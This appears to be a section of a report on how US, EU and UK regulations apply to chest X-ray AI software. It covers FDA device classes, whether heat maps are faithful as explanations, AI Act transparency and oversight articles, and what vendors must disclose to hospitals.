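This is a good objection to Holm's rule, but it doesn't justify a return to heat maps, because they can highlight the same skin fold that misled the model. The FDA used the argument to defend independent review of performance before products are sold.

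### Why image software counts as a device in the United States

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists them, and the first is that the software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A tool that segments chest X-rays does not meet this criterion, so it does not qualify for the exclusion.

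Another criterion concerns whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. For AI that supports decisions without analysing images, the FDA still focuses on whether the clinician can understand that basis, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*. Makers of such software therefore have a strong reason to explain its recommendations, since doing so can help keep it outside device regulation. Makers of X-ray software have no such incentive, because their software analyses images and would fail the first criterion even with a perfect explanation.

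The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version no longer discusses automation bias (the tendency to follow software too readily) or how urgent the clinician's decision is. The revision may free some other products from review, but the criterion on images remains.

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Carey, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. The tests the FDA requires depend on what the maker intends the device to do, and clearance doesn't mean that the FDA has found the software's heat map faithful to the model.

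### Marks and heat maps in the US device classes

The table covers the five classes that matter most for chest X-ray tools, as they appear in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, which are legally binding.

| Class of software | What it may do with the image | Main performance evidence in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Image management and processing (§ 892.2050) | Segment it to help a trained reader interpret it | No test specific to segmentation |
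| Machine-learning quantitative imaging (§ 892.2055) | Segment it and place landmarks to produce measurements | Objective measures, with Dice and Hausdorff distance among the examples |
| Medical image analyser (§ 892.2070) | Mark areas that may be abnormal | Better performance by readers who use it |
| Triage and notification (§ 892.2080) | Analyse it and send an alert, without marking it | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent images |
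| Detection and diagnosis (§ 892.2090) | Give the location and characteristics of a finding | Location accuracy, and better detection or diagnosis by readers who use it |

None of the five classes requires an explanation of the result for an individual X-ray. Makers have to describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations, but this description covers the product in general.

Under the stricter rule for triage software, a device may alert clinicians that an urgent X-ray is waiting, but it may not show them where on the X-ray to look. A pneumothorax triage tool can compute a mask internally, as the Munich systems did, and use it to move an X-ray up the queue. But a product cleared only for triage may not show that mask to the emergency physician who receives the alert.

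The class for image analysers covers software that marks, highlights "or in any other manner" draws clinicians' attention to parts of an image. A heat map over the left lung does this, even if the vendor calls it an explanation. On a plain reading, a vendor that wants to display a heat map for a finding therefore needs clearance in one of the classes that allow it. The FDA (2020) used the same terms when it moved image analysers into class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

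If detection or diagnosis software produces a picture that shows a location, its maker must also test the accuracy of that location without a reader involved. For a heat map, this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It protects a physician who uses the overlay to find the disease, but it gives makers no reason to show what the model relied on.

The rule also does not set a measure or a pass mark for location, so a claim that a product passed its location test means little without the measure, the pass mark and a position control.

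### Testing measurements, patient groups and updates

The newest of the five classes in the regulations covers quantitative imaging software, which uses segmentation to turn images into measurements. The FDA (2026) published the order for this class in June, but the classification had applied since February 2023. A tool that outlines the heart and chest to compute the cardiothoracic ratio could plausibly belong to this class.

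Besides Dice and Hausdorff distance, the rule gives Bland-Altman plots as an example of a suitable measure. These show the difference between two ways of measuring the same patients, plotted against the average of the two. Suppose the software's cardiothoracic ratio is on average 0.01 higher than the radiologist's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

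0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.02 = −0.03 to 0.05

A cardiothoracic ratio measured as 0.50 by hand could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.55 when measured by software. A clinician can use that range directly, but couldn't work it out from a Dice score of 0.97 for the heart mask.

The rule also requires test data that are independent of the training data and include enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each group. These groups can depend on imaging equipment, other diseases or confounders, which are features that may distort the result. A chest drain is an obvious confounder for pneumothorax software, though the eCFR doesn't list it.

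The success rate for a group of patients is less certain when the group is small. If a tool draws acceptable masks for 36 of 40 patients with a drain, its success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If it succeeds in 360 of 400, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. Readers who see only the 90% figure can't tell that a tool tested on 40 patients may fail in more than a fifth of patients with a drain.

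Software in this class comes with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how the maker may modify the product and test each change. The maker must publish a version history and describe how users will learabout modifications. The required performance summary covers the current version, not just the one first marketed. The rule doesn't mention heat maps, although retraining can alter them considerably even when accuracy stays the same, as Arun and colleagues found with two classifiers of the same design. A hospital that trained its radiologists on the old heat maps would need to ask for new examples after an update.

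### US guidance and transparency principles

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, published in January 2025. According to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025), the 67-page draft covers the product from design to use, including risks, data and the user interface. MedTech Dive adds that it addresses how developers should deal with transparency and bias.

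The FDA had earlier placed the final version of the guidance on its B-list, for documents it publishes if it has the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA made it a top priority for the following 12 months. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI and is accepting comments on its priorities until the end of November.

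The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices describes the agency's current thinking and won't create enforceable duties even once it is final, though a manufacturer that ignores it may well face more questions during review. A vendor that claims its heat map "meets FDA guidance" is therefore referring to voluntary recommendations that are still in draft.

The transparency principles that the FDA published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators have even less force. They describe transparency as giving the relevant people suitable information about a machine-learning device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic (how it reached a result). They emphasize information about the product, such as where it performs worse, and presenting this at the right moment. A maker can follow these principles without showing a heat map for each X-ray.

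### The European Union

Two binding laws cover chest X-ray software in the EU. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, requires makers to show that software performs reliably for its intended purpose and to tell users about its performance, remaining risks and limits. It doesn't require an explanation for each image.

The AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, which is the case for most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions have to cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they also have to describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output. "Where applicable" suggests that makers have to document an explanation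 feature if the product has one, but don't have to include one in every product.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who supervise a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't make heat maps compulsory. An editable mask with clear instructions and a warning when the model's confidence is low could arguably satisfy it. A heat map that makes radiologists more likely to accept a wrong mask would work against the article's purpose, even if the maker had added it to improve transparency.

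Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the AI systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I instead, so the right normally doesn't cover them and isn't a legal reason to provide heat maps.

There may be an exception, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. It is debatable whether that category covers software that reorders a queue of X-rays. Even if it does, the right to an explanation belongs to the patient and concerns the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. A hospital could explain these in two sentences, and a heat map alone would probably not be a clear explanation for most patients.

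The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A December 2025 proposal from the European Commission would remove medical devices from the direct scope of these requirements. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to chest X-ray software from August 2028 unless legislators adopt the proposal.

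### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under 2002 rules derived from older EU law. The rules require a device to be safe, perform as intended and come with adequate instructions, but they do not require explanations of individual results. The MHRA is the British partner in the 2024 transparency principles, which are not binding in the UK either.

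The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether the National Health Service should use a product that is already legal to sell. In 2023, it assessed AI software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. NICE asked for more research before it could recommend the software. Centres already using it could continue only if a clinician also reviewed the X-rays and the centre evaluated the results.

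NICE was mainly concerned about the lack of evidence on the software's accuracy and its effects on patients and services. Better overlays wouldn't have provided that evidence. The assessment covered lung cancer in patients referred from primary care, so it is of little use for judging software for pneumothorax in an emergency department.

### What makers have to disclose

In the United States, a device's labelling should give a hospital much of the evidence that the Validation View relies on. For detection and diagnosis software, the eCFR requires the labelling to describe the intended patients and user, the reading procedure and how to interpret the output. The labelling must also name situations in which the device may fail and summarise its performance tests.

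How useful that summary is depends on its detail. A radiologist learns almost nothing from "Performance may be lower on poor-quality images." An intensive care unit could decide whether to buy the tool if the summary reported that the tool found 83% of small pneumothoraces on upright X-rays and 60% on supine ones, with the number of patients in each group.

Both radiologists and the purchasing department need this information. Lekadir and colleagues recommend that every AI tool come with training material that covers its strengths and limitations, warns users against trusting it too much, and is updated as hospitals learn more about the tool's effects.

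Makers must disclose a fair amount about performance, but not most of what a hospital would need to judge a heat map as an explanation. The US labelling rules don't require them to name the heat map method, state which model's output it explains, or report a test of its faithfulness to that model. A maker could report location accuracy in full and still leave radiologists believing that the bright area shows what the model based its output on.

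A hospital can close part of this gap in its purchasing contract. It can ask for the mask's location results, broken down by finding size and by whether a chest drain is present, and for a deletion test of the heat map that includes an equally large comparison area. If the vendor has only the location results, the contract can require the vendor to label the overlay as a suggested location, not an explanation.
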